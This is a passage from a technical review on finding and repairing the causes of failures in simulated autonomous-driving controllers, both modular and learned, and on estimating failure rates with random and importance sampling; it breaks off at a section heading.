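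The third group contains only two failures, but both were collisions with a stationary car. Although perception reliably detected the car only from about 20 metres, the ego vehicle could brake at 6 metres per second squared and needed only about 6.5 metres to stop. Kim and colleagues blame the collisions on the step that smooths the path for comfort, which prevented full braking.

This explanation is incomplete. A stopping distance of 6.5 metres at that rate implies a speed of 8.8 metres per second. Gentle, steady braking at 2 metres per second squared would have been enough to stop the car from that speed within 20 metres. Either braking started very late, or the smoothing weakened it far more than comfort requires, or perception lost track of the other car again. Replaying the run with true positions, and then with the smoothing switched off, would help distinguish these possibilities.

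### What four successful patches prove

Kim and colleagues patched four of the 15 causes. Two were the refused lane change and the stop-sign deadlock. The other two affected how the car edges around obstacles and how it picks a place to pull over in an emergency. The four causes account for 186 of the 520 behaviours. These behaviours disappeared after the patches, and the researchers saw no side effects in later tests.

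This is good evidence that the patched code contributed to the failures, for the same reason that a module replacement is, but weaker evidence that the faults are gone. Kim and colleagues report that after the patch, the car in the stop-sign case changed lanes at the proper time, which removes the event that triggered the rerouting. If a blocked road made the planner reroute at the same spot, the car might still get stuck behind its virtual wall. A better test of the patch would force the planner to reroute just after the car crosses the stop line.

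The finding of no side effects also depends on how much of the planner the tests exercised. Kim and colleagues' main tests covered 63% of the decision outcomes in the code they measured. The stage in which the car creeps into a junction before turning right at traffic lights never ran, because the car was always going fast enough for the planner to skip it. If a patch had broken that stage, similar tests would not have revealed it.

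The researchers did not patch the comfort-smoothing fault because they judged that changing path optimisation could break situations the planner already handled well. They also judged that fixing other causes would require features Apollo did not yet have. The four causes they patched were among the easier ones to repair, so the success of those patches doesn't show that the other diagnoses are right.

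### Changing the surroundings and the settings

An earlier method looks for a software setting to change instead of a line of code. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with LAV, an open-source controller that stopped abruptly in a roundabout. Removing a red truck from the scene let the car drive on. LAV brakes whenever a neural network estimates the probability that braking is necessary at more than 0.1, and the truck, which looked a little like a red light, had raised that estimate to about 0.2. Raising the threshold to 0.5 also let the car drive on, with the truck back in place.

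ROCAS automates this reasoning in four steps:

1. Rebuild the accident in a simulator from the logged positions.
2. Use a genetic search to find a small change to the surroundings that prevents the accident, favouring objects close to the car and in front of it.
3. Compare the modules' messages in the accident run and the accident-free run to find which module diverged first.
4. Restore the surroundings and change that module's settings until the accident disappears.

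For the third step, ROCAS scores each pair of messages by how much of their content differs. For example, if two planning messages each contain a lane number and a path of four points, and only one point differs, the score is the average of 0 for the lane and 1/4 for the path, or 0.125. Two runs never match perfectly, so ROCAS looks for a sudden jump in the score and traces the jumps back from the control module, allowing up to three seconds between one module and the next.

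In the fourth step, the car must drive as it originally did until shortly before the accident. Otherwise, a setting that kept the car parked would count as a fix.

Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types and found a responsible setting for 10 types. In the other two, the controller lacked a feature that no setting could supply, such as a way to avoid a vehicle that approaches from the side while the car is stationary. Apollo has 1,114 settings, and a 12-hour search without the third step found none that prevented the accident. Feng and colleagues report that this step removes 85.8% of the settings from the search, but that figure is an unweighted average over four modules, including control, which caused none of these accidents. For planning, the module most often responsible, the step removes 80%.

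A setting that prevents an accident isn't necessarily safe to use. In one type of accident, LAV stopped for the wrong traffic light, and ROCAS prevented this by raising the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. With that setting, the car would brake for a real red light only if the network's estimated probability of a red light was above 90%. Feng and colleagues checked for new hazards with 200 small variations of the original accidents, and the car completed more missions with every new setting than with the old one. But variations on needless stops are a poor test of whether the car still stops when it should. The researchers say that ROCAS can help to tune settings but doesn't fix them.

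### Searching for failures of one module

ROCAS starts from an accident and looks for the module responsible, whereas MoDitector searches for crashes caused only by a module that the tester has chosen. MoDitector's search favours runs in which the ego vehicle comes close to another road user and the chosen module makes large errors while the other modules make small ones.

This only works if the tool evaluates each module against the inputs it received. If perception places a car half a metre too far left, MoDitector shifts the car's true future path by the same half metre before comparing it with the prediction, so that it doesn't count the perception error as a prediction error. It counts a planning error if the planned path would hit an object where the earlier modules predicted it would be. For control, it compares the planned position and speed with the actual ones. A crash counts only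 if the chosen module made an error in the last half-second and no other module did.

In tests on Pylot in four traffic situations, with three hours per search, the average numbers of such crashes were:

| Search method | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.7 | 23.3 | 34.0 | 4.6 | 69.6 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 13.0 | 25.3 | 29.3 | 6.7 | 74.3 |
| BehAVExplor | 18.3 | 19.3 | 34.3 | 7.0 | 78.9 |
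| MoDitector | 55.3 | 75.3 | 71.7 | 14.3 | 216.6 |

The two existing tools hardly beat random testing here, which suggests that searching for crashes in general is a poor way to find a particular module's weaknesses. MoDitector's lead is partly due to the measure, since it is the only one of the four methods that searches for this kind of crash.

Wang and colleagues checked the diagnoses by replacing the faulty module's output with correct information. Supplying true object positions eliminated 89.2% of the perception crashes, and supplying true future paths eliminated 89.3% of the prediction crashes. In the remaining crashes, the later modules still produced unsafe driving from correct information, so they contributed to the failure even though MoDitector had found no error in them.

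For planning and control, 100% of the crashes disappeared, but this check is much weaker, because both components were replaced with immediate braking. The figure is also surprising, because the braking began at the first error within the last half-second before the crash. Half a second of braking at 8 metres per second squared shortens the distance travelled by only 1 metre. Either that metre was enough to avoid all these crashes, or the braking started earlier than the description implies.

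### Diagnosis from a recording

After an incident on the road or at a customer's site, a team may have only a recording and no simulation that reproduces it. Two systems from 2026 use language models to suggest causes from recordings alone.

Zheng and colleagues built HINT, a tool that traces failures in Apollo 9.0 to the faulty module and code. It lines up the modules' outputs in time, draws the scene from above and finds the interval in which the car broke a requirement. It then uses language models to suggest a faulty module and check whether that module's inputs explain its output. Within the module, HINT compares each task's documented behaviour with what its code does. It identified the right module for 8 of 9 real bugs and listed the right class, a unit of code that groups related functions, among its top five for 7 of them. When the researchers removed the description of the scene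 and left only numbers, HINT identified the right module for only 3 bugs. The failures in these tests came at most five seconds after the faulty behaviour, so the results may not carry over to faults that take longer to cause a failure.

In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, published in November, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) describe the other system, which diagnoses faults in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. It starts from a short incident report and a recording of several gigabytes. Conventional programs find the relevant minutes and select the unusual signals, from which a language model writes a timeline. Up to five language-model agents then investigate separately, using different methods such as building a tree of possible causes or tracing the code. The system merges their proposals and ranks a cause higher if several agents reached it.

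One of these agents checks the theory of whoever reported the incident, and the others never see that theory. In one case, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp and, in some repeat runs, drove onto it. The software searched for undrivable ground only below a certain speed, and the truck had briefly exceeded its speed limit, which switched the search off. The reporter had blamed the speed control. A single agent that saw this theory followed it and missed the defect, while the group of agents found the defect but ranked it third. Such theories are still worth checking, because in another incident only the agent that examined the reporter's theory found an explanation that both human experts gave the top score.

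On 12 past incidents, the system listed a file that needed changing among its top three causes in 10, compared with 8 for the single agent. Their results differed on four incidents, with the system succeeding on three and the single agent on one, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The system's median cost was $8.69 per incident, compared with $0.94 for the single agent, but this is still very little compared with the cost of an engineer's time.

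Finding the right file is easier than explaining the failure. Two engineers who knew the actual repairs judged whether any of the top three explanations identified the defect. One accepted an explanation in 9 incidents and the other in 4. In three incidents, the system identified the right file or module but both engineers rejected its explanations. A team can use the ranked list to decide what to investigate first. Seegers and colleagues suggest testing each proposed cause by generating simulated scenarios from it. A team should do this, or inspect the code closely, before writing a patch.

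### Checking a patch

Software researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests. *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (2026) points out that such a patch may still be wrong because the tests are incomplete. *PatchIsland* (2026) gives the example of a patch that suppresses the symptom by removing a critical function. The driving equivalent is a patch that makes the controller crawl everywhere, which the oracle's progress requirement should catch.

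The team first reruns the failure case with and without the patch. A few runs are enough if the case fails consistently without the patch, but intermittent failures need more. If the old controller crashed in 40% of replays, it would still pass three in a row 22% of the time, so three passes with the patch are weak evidence that the patch works. The old controller would pass ten in a row only 0.6% of the time. For a case that failed in 10% of replays, it takes 29 passes in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

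The team should also check that the danger still occurs when the patched controller is tested. Suppose the patched controller drives 1 metre per second slower for the ten seconds before the cut-in, and the other car follows a fixed timetable. The gap is then 25 metres instead of 15, and even the old controller would have passed. Triggering the cut-in by the distance between the cars instead of by time prevents this.

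The patched controller should then be tested on variants of the failure case. Suppose a patch shortens controller B's planning delay from 1.3 seconds to 1.0, so that braking starts after 1.2 seconds. The car now avoids a collision in the 15-metre cut-in by 7 centimetres, but still crashes when the cut-in is at 14 metres. Variants should also include situations that need no reaction, such as a car that drifts towards the lane line and back. A patch that brakes at any sideways movement would pass every cut-in test but make rear-end collisions more likely.

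Some variants should stay hidden from whoever writes the patch. Shaw and colleagues warn that automatically generated repairs can overfit the test suite and cause new faults elsewhere. The danger grows when a coding agent revises its patch after each test. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the test results then help to select the patch. Passing those tests is therefore no longer independent evidence that the patch is correct.

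Finally, the team reruns all earlier failure cases, including those traced to other modules, because modules often compensate for one another's errors. If perception used to place cars too close, engineers may have tuned the planner to accept smaller gaps, and correcting perception alone would make the planner accept gaps that are too small. The team should also rerun a sample of tests that the controller has always passed, because old failures don't cover situations the controller used to handle safely.

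Running 500 fail cases takes 24 hours on one machine, at the 173 seconds per simulation that Wang and colleagues measured. For frequent small updates, a team can run the most informative tests first. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) presents a tool, CRISP, that selects and orders simulations so that safety violations are likely to appear early. Reordering keeps every test, but leaving tests out can hide a new fault, so the full set should still run before the software goes into any vehicle.

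## Finding and repairing the causes of failure in learned controllers

The behaviour of a learned controller that turns camera images into a path comes from millions of numbers set during training. Few of these mean anything on their own, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. Replacing one module's output works only in a controller with separate modules. An engineer can still change an obstacle, the car's heading or the speed reading, for example, and rerun the fail case to see whether the outcome changes.

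### Which objects caused the crash

In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) distinguish reproducing a failure from preventing it, two aims that engineers often confuse. A sufficient explanation is a set of objects that reproduces the crash when the tester removes everything else. A necessary explanation is a set whose removal from the full scene prevents the crash. Each set must be minimal, meaning that it no longer meets its definition if any object is left out.

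In one example, a car driven by a neural network hits obstacle 6 on a cluttered track. The car still crashes when the track has only obstacles 3, 5 and 6, or only obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing just obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 remain. Removing 1 and 3 together does prevent it, so they form a necessary explanation, even though those two obstacles alone don't cause the crash. Removing obstacle 6 also prevents the crash, but only because it is the obstacle the car hits.

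The same thing happens in traffic. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* describes a car that waits to turn left while two others approach. If the tester removes either one, the turning car still waits for the other, so removing one car at a time suggests that neither matters. The paper instead adds each car separately to an empty junction, which shows that either is enough to make the turning car wait. But this method would find nothing on the track, where three obstacles together cause the crash.

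*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) applies sufficient explanations to driving failures. These explanations help testers produce more tests. If an explanation consists of obstacles 3, 5 and 6, for example, the tester keeps those obstacles and varies the rest. A necessary explanation helps the tester find a similar scene in which the car passes, and comparing the two scenes shows what the controller couldn't handle.

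With 15 obstacles there are 32,768 possible sets to remove, and with 19 there are 524,288. Yaacov and colleagues shorten the search for a necessary explanation as follows:

1. Remove 50 random sets of obstacles, one set per run, and note which removals change the outcome.
2. Score each obstacle by the smallest such set that contains it. An obstacle in a set of two scores 1/2, and one in a set of five scores 1/5.
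3. Starting with the highest scores, remove more and more obstacles until the outcome changes.
4. Put back any that turn out not to matter.

In one series of tests with 18 obstacles, this took 60 runs, compared with 264 for trying every set in order of size. In another, with 19 obstacles in the MetaDrive simulator, it took 324 runs, compared with 340. At 13 minutes per run, as in one earlier CARLA study, 324 runs would take almost three days. A team could spend that long on one representative of each failure mode, but hardly on every fail case.

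The researchers also used necessary explanations to search for the passing scene closest to each failure, with 400 runs per failure. On a narrow, winding track with 19 obstacles, the resulting scenes differed from the original by 0.42 on average, compared with 0.67 for DeCaF, an existing method, and 1.03 for random changes. On the simpler simulator's tracks, random changes avoided the original crash just as reliably, so the advantage of necessary explanations there is that the changes are smaller and more informative.

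Yaacov and colleagues' definition could mislead a team because it counts the outcome as changed even if the car hits a different obstacle instead, so someone has to check that the run passes. The obstacles in these tests also stand still and are either present or absent, but another car's speed can't be removed the way an obstacle can. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to inputs that vary continuously.

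### Attention and written reasons as evidence

Rerunning scenes is slow, so engineers may look inside the network instead. Many learned controllers rely on attention, which uses weights to set how much information from each part of the input goes into the output. These weights may not show which objects the controller responded to, although engineers often display them as if they did.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, tested this on PlanT 2.0, a learned planner that receives a list of nearby objects instead of images. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they removed each object in turn and measured how far the planned speed and path changed. Reordering the list also changes the plan slightly, so they called an object relevant only if removing it changed the speed by more than 2 metres per second or the path by more than 1.5 metres on average. These limits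 are higher than 99% of the changes caused by reordering. They then checked whether the objects with the highest attention were the relevant ones.

The table shows the results for one common way of adding up the weights. Recall is the share of relevant objects that attention picked out, and precision is the share of picked objects that were relevant.

| Scene | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one object picked |
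|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, one lane each way | 98.3% | – | 27.9% |
| Straight road, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Intersection, one lane each way | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Intersection, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

Attention has slightly lower recall than a method that always found exactly one of two relevant objects, which would score 50%. The recall and precision figures come from different cut-offs, each chosen to give the best result, so no single cut-off achieves both.

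PlanT 2.0's attention tends to concentrate on the vehicle directly ahead. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that this is because the planner learned from a rule-based driver that sets its speed based on that vehicle. In one of their scenes, the attention weights are high for a car leaving the intersection but not for the one crossing the planner's path.

The precision figures are probably too low. Removing one object at a time fails to identify objects that mask each other, as Lusvarghi and Gozalvez point out in their work on the left turn. An object that changes the speed by 1.5 metres per second also counts as irrelevant here. Neither problem explains the missed objects, because removing them did change the plan. An attention map can suggest which object to remove first, but only rerunning the controller without that object provides evidence that it affected the plan.

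Some controllers also write out their reasons, but these reasons are no more reliable. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., November 2026), a study of why driving models fail at turns, examined Alpamayo 1.5, a model that writes a sentence before each plan. Within 25 metres of a turn, the model mentioned the turn in at most 17% of its sentences. It kept its speed after writing that it should stop or yield, just as it did after writing that it should go.

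### Pairs of familiar and unfamiliar routes

A controller may succeed by relying on a cue that happened to be present in all its training scenes. A tester can find such a cue by changing it and keeping everything else the same. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) does this with 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same road, starting positions and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA situation and the other a version that the controllers had not met in training, such as an animal crossing instead of a pedestrian.

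Across seven learned controllers, the success rate was on average 15 percentage points lower on the unfamiliar routes, a relative drop of 22.8%. PlanT 2.0's success rate fell from 85% to 58%. It receives the true position of every object, so missed detections can't explain the drop.

Among the four strongest controllers, a score that combines success with driving quality fell most, by 54%, in situations that called for unfamiliar behaviour, such as stopping because vehicles or hay bales block the whole road. It fell by 34% where the car had to steer around something unfamiliar, but by only 7% where it had to slow down or stop for such a thing.

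Some pairs isolate a single cue. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 at a construction site with traffic cones and 0 when the researchers removed the cones but left the large warning sign. TransFuser++, a successor to Transfuser that also uses lidar, depended on the sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 without it. PlanT 2.0 also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that wasn't in its way, perhaps because the mailbox stood where a cone usually does. Both controllers seem to have learned to change lanes when a scene resembles the usual layout of a construction site, largely regardless of whether the lane is blocked.

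To check that a competent driver could pass the unfamiliar routes, Gerstenecker and colleagues extended a rule-based driver with access to true positions, and it succeeded on 95% of them. The results for single cues are less certain than the overall drop, because the 100 pairs cover 17 types of situation, with only about six pairs for each.

### A simple turn that leading models fail

The LaWanle study looks at a much more ordinary situation, a left or right turn of about 90 degrees at a junction. It uses 269 turns: 99 from HUGSIM, 57 from AlpaSim and 113 from Odyssey, a newer simulator of the same kind. A human driver made each turn in the original recording.

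Developers mostly compare end-to-end models on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark that scores a four-second plan from a recorded moment. The four models with NAVSIM scores produced successful plans on 86 to 95% of its turns. In closed loop, the six released models passed an average of 36% of the turns, as did the four with NAVSIM scores, even though the rules were more lenient and allowed running a red light. The best result for a released model on any simulator was 68%, whereas replays of the human drives passed 88 to 100%.

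NAVSIM gives a model little chance to fail in this way. About half of its turns begin with the car already turning, so a model only has to continue the turn. Every moment also comes from a drive in which a human had kept the car well positioned.

Gao and colleagues count five kinds of failure, and exclude runs that ended for reasons unrelated to turning, such as a collision that another vehicle caused. On HUGSIM, the results as percentages of the scored runs were:

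| Model | Passed | Left the road | At-fault collision | Didn't take the turn | Stalled | Didn't reach the junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 68 | 6 | 3 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| UniAD | 57 | 36 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| DrivoR | 54 | 14 | 6 | 22 | 1 | 3 |
| garage | 51 | 22 | 5 | 3 | 17 | 3 |
| AutoVLA | 42 | 43 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 42 | 17 | 2 | 6 | 30 | 3 |

Sorting the failures this way shows that one remedy won't suit all the models. WA-JEPA and DrivoR mostly fail by driving past the turn, and changing their inputs shows why. At T-junctions, switching WA-JEPA's navigation command from left to right moved the end of its plan by less than one degree, while the same switch turned UniAD's plan by about 80 degrees. WA-JEPA had hardly needed the command in training, because the images and the car's motion nearly always revealed the turn. When the researchers set the command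 to "straight" on 300 recorded turns, WA-JEPA still planned the turn in 279 of them.

DrivoR follows the command to turn only at low speed. It reached the junctions where it missed the turn at a median of 8.6 metres per second, whereas the human drivers it learned from had usually slowed down before turning. When the researchers replayed 110 missed turns with a false speed reading of 2 metres per second, the model turned in 63 of them and passed the test in 33. Raising the reading by the same amount instead produced only one pass.

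This is good evidence of a learned shortcut, but it doesn't show how to repair it. When the researchers slowed the car itself to 2.5 metres per second, DrivoR turned in the same 63 cases but passed only 13, because it stalled in the turn or swung into the kerb.

### How a few degrees of heading decide a turn

Many of the other failures happen after the model has begun the turn. To study them, Gao and colleagues ran each HUGSIM turn from eight different starts. Seven were 25 metres before the junction and the eighth was 40 metres before it. Of the seven, one was unchanged, and the others shifted the car half a metre to either side, rotated it 3 degrees either way, or made it 1 metre per second faster or slower. Most models passed 23 to 41% of the turns from some starts but not from others.

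The approach to the junction doesn't explain the difference. In four in five starts, the car's heading ten metres before the junction was within 2 degrees of that in the passing starts for the same turn, yet two in five of these starts still failed. The researchers then paired failing starts with passing ones. Before the junction, the failing car was further off the human driver's heading in 42 to 63% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. Five metres past the end of the approach, inside the turn, it was further off in 82% of pairs.

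That figure alone doesn't show what causes the failures, since a car that is leaving the road for any reason will point the wrong way. Gao and colleagues therefore changed the heading themselves. They took turns that a model normally passes and rotated the car on the spot as it entered the junction. As a control, they shifted it sideways by 5 centimetres. The numbers of turns that then failed were:

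| Change at the junction entry | garage | The researchers' own model | WA-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated 4° towards the inside of the turn | 3 of 17 | 5 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| Rotated 4° towards the outside | 0 of 17 | 0 of 26 | 14 of 44 |
| Shifted 5 cm | 0 of 34 | 1 of 54 | 0 of 88 |

An error of 4 degrees in the wrong direction causes failures in between a fifth and a third of the turns, and which direction is wrong depends on the model. However, the 5-centimetre shift is a weak control, because a car that drives 10 metres with an uncorrected error of 4 degrees ends up 70 centimetres off its line. A larger shift might also cause failures.

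In the opposite experiment, the researchers took failed turns and rotated each plan before it reached the software that steers the car, to correct the car's heading error relative to the human driver's path. The median correction was 0.7 degrees on AlpaSim and 1.8 degrees on Odyssey. This rescued 36 of 71 turns, while rotations of the same size in a random direction rescued 3. Correcting the car's sideways position as well did not rescue any additional turns.

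The random rotations are a much better control because they rule out the possibility that disturbing the plan in any way would have helped. The rescue rate may still overestimate the rate for failed turns in general, since 42 of the 71 were chosen because the car had run wide. The correction also requires the human driver's path, so it can diagnose a failure but can't run in a real car.

Together, the experiments show that these models often correct a small heading error too weakly. They don't show what in the network causes this, and the network may not be the only cause. When the researchers replaced Odyssey's steering software with a version like AlpaSim's, their own model passed only 6 of 12 turns it had passed before. A team should therefore repeat this kind of test with the control module the vehicle will use.

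### Retraining on the controller's own mistakes

Gao and colleagues then tried to train a model to turn. They started with the lane-keeping model from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, which was not designed for turns at junctions. They left the part that processes images unchanged and retrained the layers after it, which contain 19 million of the model's 385 million parameters (5%).

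The model first learned from recorded human drives, including some views shifted off the driver's path. This raised its pass rate on the AlpaSim turns from 19% to 51%. Next, it learned from its own driving, using a method called DAgger (dataset aggregation):

1. Let the model drive in simulated training scenes.
2. For each position it reaches, have a program with access to the map work out a path back to the correct lane.
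3. Add these positions and paths to the training data and retrain.
4. Let the new model drive, and repeat.

The pass rate rose to 76%. The model also improved on simulators it had not trained in, from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM. Collecting the data took about 28 hours on a graphics processor, and the final training run took about one hour.

To check what caused the improvement, the researchers repeated the training without the examples labelled from the model's own driving. The pass rate was 9 to 15 points lower on all three simulators, so these examples helped. But they account for only part of the second stage's 25-point gain on AlpaSim, because that stage also used almost twice as many training steps and added other kinds of examples.

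Much of the model's lead on Odyssey comes from reaching junctions that other models never reached. On the 46 turns that all the models reached, this one passed 47% and came fifth.

### Why practising recoveries did not improve the turns

The retrained model still failed a quarter of the AlpaSim turns and about half of the others. Small heading errors seemed to cause many of these failures, so the researchers added training examples of recovery from such errors. To make this recovery data, they pushed the car off its line near junctions and labelled the way back. These examples made up a quarter of each training batch.

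The model learned what the new training data showed it. It recovered on 23 of 27 AlpaSim turns with an injected push, while a control model trained for just as long without the new data recovered on 14. But on turns it drove by itself, the model passed no more than the control on any simulator, and on HUGSIM it passed 17 percentage points fewer.

Further tests showed that the model had come to rely too much on the navigation route. When the researchers moved the route sideways by 1.75 metres, the model's planned path moved with it by 0.67 metres, compared with 0.30 metres for the control. In the training examples, the route had always marked the correct lane, so the model could easily get back to the lane by steering towards the route. Odyssey's routes often lie outside the lane at corners. Of 12 Odyssey turns that the model had driven cleanly before this training, it drove only 2 cleanly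 afterwards, but 11 when given an accurate route.

The researchers next shifted the route at random during training so that the model couldn't depend on it. Two versions of the model trained this way passed 8 and 9 percentage points more of the Odyssey turns than the models they started from. A control model trained for the same number of steps without new data also improved, and the gain over that control was too small to distinguish from chance. Without the control, a team would probably have credited the new data with an improvement that came mostly from longer training.

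A search for fail cases often forces the controller into failure, for example with an adversary that steers into its path. Training on the moments just before the crash may teach the controller little more than how to escape that adversary. It seems better to use the fail case to choose the type of road and traffic, let the controller drive through many ordinary variations of those conditions, and label the mistakes it makes by itself. The team then has to collect new examples after each round of training, because the retrained controller will make different mistakes.

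This evidence comes from one model, and the researchers did most of its extra training runs only once. It shows that recovering from the injected errors is the wrong measure of success, but it doesn't prove that recovery data never help.

### Diagnosis by a language model and generated training data

*CorrectAD* tries to automate the whole process, from diagnosis to new training data. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CorrectAD*, define a failure as a planned path that would hit something. Their system then works in five steps:

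1. A language model that can read images (GPT-4o) looks at the camera views and the planned path, and attributes the failure to the foreground, the background or the weather.
2. It describes the cause in more detail and writes a request for training data, such as dimly lit scenes with unclear road markings.
3. It finds existing training scenes that match the request and takes their layouts.
4. A video generator produces new camera footage for those layouts.
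5. The controller trains on the old and new data together, and the process starts again.

After three rounds, UniAD's open-loop collision rate on the nuScenes validation scenes had fallen by 39%, from 0.31% to 0.19%.

Choosing training data to match the diagnosed failures seems to matter. The collision rate was 0.35% after training on random duplicates of old scenes and 0.31% after training on generated scenes that did not target the failures. It was 0.29% with existing scenes that matched the failures and 0.19% with generated scenes that matched them. For another controller, VAD, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.22% to 0.20%.

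The headline result is that CorrectAD corrected 62.5% of failure cases, but the published counts don't support this:

| Round | Failures left from the previous round | New failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 22 |
| 1 | 18 | 1 | 19 |
| 2 | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 14 |

The total number of failures fell by 8, or 36%. In the last round, 10 of the previous 16 failures remained. This is exactly 62.5%, so the published figure appears to be the share that the system did not correct. Over the three rounds, 16 failures disappeared and 8 new ones appeared. The number of new failures grew each round, which is a reason to check for them after every round.

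The diagnoses are less reliable than their scores suggest. The language model chose the same broad category as human experts about 92% of the time, but there were only three categories. In one example, both the experts and the language model blamed a slippery road for the collision. A slippery road can't cause a collision in an open-loop test, where the planned path comes from recorded images and no vehicle drives it. Poor visibility in the rain, which they also mentioned, is a possible cause. The team could test this by generating the same scene in dry weather and checking whether the planned path still hits something.

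### Why some fail cases must stay out of training

A retrained controller, like a patched one, needs to be tested on scenarios that were not used in the repair. It may have learned a general rule, such as stopping when the road is blocked, or only how to respond to one hay bale. Fail2Drive's rules therefore forbid training on its routes, its scenario definitions or the objects it adds to CARLA.

A team should hold out whole junctions for testing rather than a random fifth of the fail cases, because many fail cases are near-copies of one another. Suppose there are eight starts for each turn, and each start is held out with a probability of one in five. The chance that none of the other seven starts for a held-out start's turn are in the training data is 0.2⁷, or about 1 in 78,000. HUGSIM's 99 turns lie at only 22 places, so even splitting by junction leaves few independent tests.

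Holding out an entire failure mode from training also helps. If the team trains the controller on roads blocked by trucks and vans, it can test the controller on roads blocked by hay bales. This shows whether the controller has learned to stop for anything solid or only to recognise trucks.

Held-out cases lose their value if the team uses them to choose between versions of the controller. Gao and colleagues found that five models passed 64% of turns on the simulator their developers had trained on or reported results for, compared with 36% on the other two simulators. Some of these models had never trained on that simulator's scenes, but their developers may have kept the versions that scored well there.

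Within a single project, too, the best of many versions will often look good by luck. LaWanle reports 17 versions of its retrained model, one of which seemed to beat an earlier control on both Odyssey and HUGSIM. When that version's training was repeated from two other starting models, the average over all three showed no improvement on HUGSIM.

A team should therefore divide its fail cases into three groups: one for training, one for comparing versions, and one that it opens only after choosing the version to release. If that version fails cases in the last group and the team retrains on them, it needs new cases to test the next release. After retraining, as after a patch, the team should rerun tests that earlier versions passed, including easy ones, because retraining can change behaviour anywhere, even when it alters only 5% of the parameters.

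## From simulated failures to a failure rate on the road

After the repairs, a team may want to know how often the controller would still fail on the road. They can't estimate this from the number of failure cases, because the search was designed to find them. Warner and colleagues got crash rates of 0%, 3.1% and 94.6% for the same truck controller in the same cut-in scenario, depending only on how they chose the sensor errors.

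Some studies nevertheless treat the output of a search as a measure of risk. Moss and colleagues, for example, include the search's failure rate among their risk measures. This rate can help to compare two controllers tested with the same search, although the search may have adapted better to one controller's weaknesses than to the other's. Li and colleagues criticise studies that report failure rates without statistical evidence that the results would hold in the real world.

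### What a clean result allows

If the team draws its test conditions at random from a model of real traffic, even a result with no failures puts a limit on the rate. By the same reasoning as for miles driven without a death, the highest failure rate r that is still consistent with n independent passes, at 95% confidence, is

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 2,000 runs without a failure, the limit is 0.15%. If a vehicle meets one such cut-in every 10 miles, a rate of 0.15% would still mean a crash about every 6,700 miles.

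The limit applies only to the scenario, disturbances, simulator and software version tested. The runs must also be independent. If a team runs 200 traffic scenes ten times each, and the scene determines the outcome, the team has only 200 independent samples and the limit is 1.5%.

Stronger claims need stronger assumptions. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a driving test with a set of cases for each skill. A controller that passes every case in a set is said to have that skill at a stated confidence level. *Part II* (2026), by the same researchers, reports that Autoware.Universe, the current version of Autoware, passed all 36 cut-in cases, which were chosen to give 95% confidence. Passing 36 randomly chosen cases would only show, with the same confidence, that the failure rate is below 8%.

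The difference comes from assuming that a controller that passes one case will also pass the cases close to it. For cut-ins, Liu and colleagues set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. That is hard to accept for controllers like those Li and colleagues mapped, because some of them crashed in cases right beside ones they had passed.

### Importance sampling with numbers

Plain random sampling becomes too slow when failures are rare. Importance sampling speeds it up by drawing the conditions x from a distribution q(x) that makes failures common, then correcting for this. Each failure gets a weight, p(x)/q(x), which compares how likely its conditions are on the road with how likely they were in the test:

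failure rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs that failed.

Suppose there is only one disturbance, which follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), and the controller fails whenever the disturbance exceeds 4. The true failure rate is 3.2 in 100,000. To estimate this rate with a standard error of 10% of its value, plain sampling needs 1 / (0.000032 × 0.1²), or roughly 3.2 million runs.

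Now suppose the team draws the disturbance from a normal distribution centred on 4. About half of the runs fail, and the weight works out as e^(8 − 4x). Five draws might look like this:

| Disturbance | Result | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | pass | not needed | 0 |
| 3.6 | pass | not needed | 0 |
| 4.1 | failure | 0.000225 | 0.000225 |
| 4.5 | failure | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |
| 5.0 | failure | 0.000006 | 0.000006 |

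The contributions add up to 0.000276, and dividing by 5 gives 5.5 in 100,000. This estimate is too high but already has the right order of magnitude, whereas the unweighted share of failures is 60%. With about 450 draws, the standard error falls to 10% of the true rate. Plain sampling would need about 7,000 times as many runs to reach the same precision here.

The saving depends heavily on how rare the failure is. If the controller failed whenever the disturbance exceeded 2, the rate would be 2.3%. Plain sampling would need about 4,300 runs and a sampler centred on 2 would need about 230, so the saving would be only a factor of 18.

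### A failure region that the sampler misses

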